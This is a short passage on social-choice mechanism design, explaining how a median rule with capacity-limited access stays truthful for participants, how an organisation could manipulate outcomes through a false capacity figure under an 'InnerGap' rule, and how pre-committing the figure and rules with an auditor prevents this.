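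The median with access by true fit is truthful for any number of places, so a false capacity figure gives no one a reason to lie under it. But a false figure can shut people out unnecessarily, and under Walsh's InnerGap rule it can also move the settings, for example from 15 and 70 with five places at each to 10 and 75 with seven. An organisation that announced its capacity after seeing the reports could therefore pick the pair of settings it preferred. To prevent this, it can give the auditor a dated copy of the capacity figure, the access rule, the tie-breaks and the phantoms before it collects any positions.
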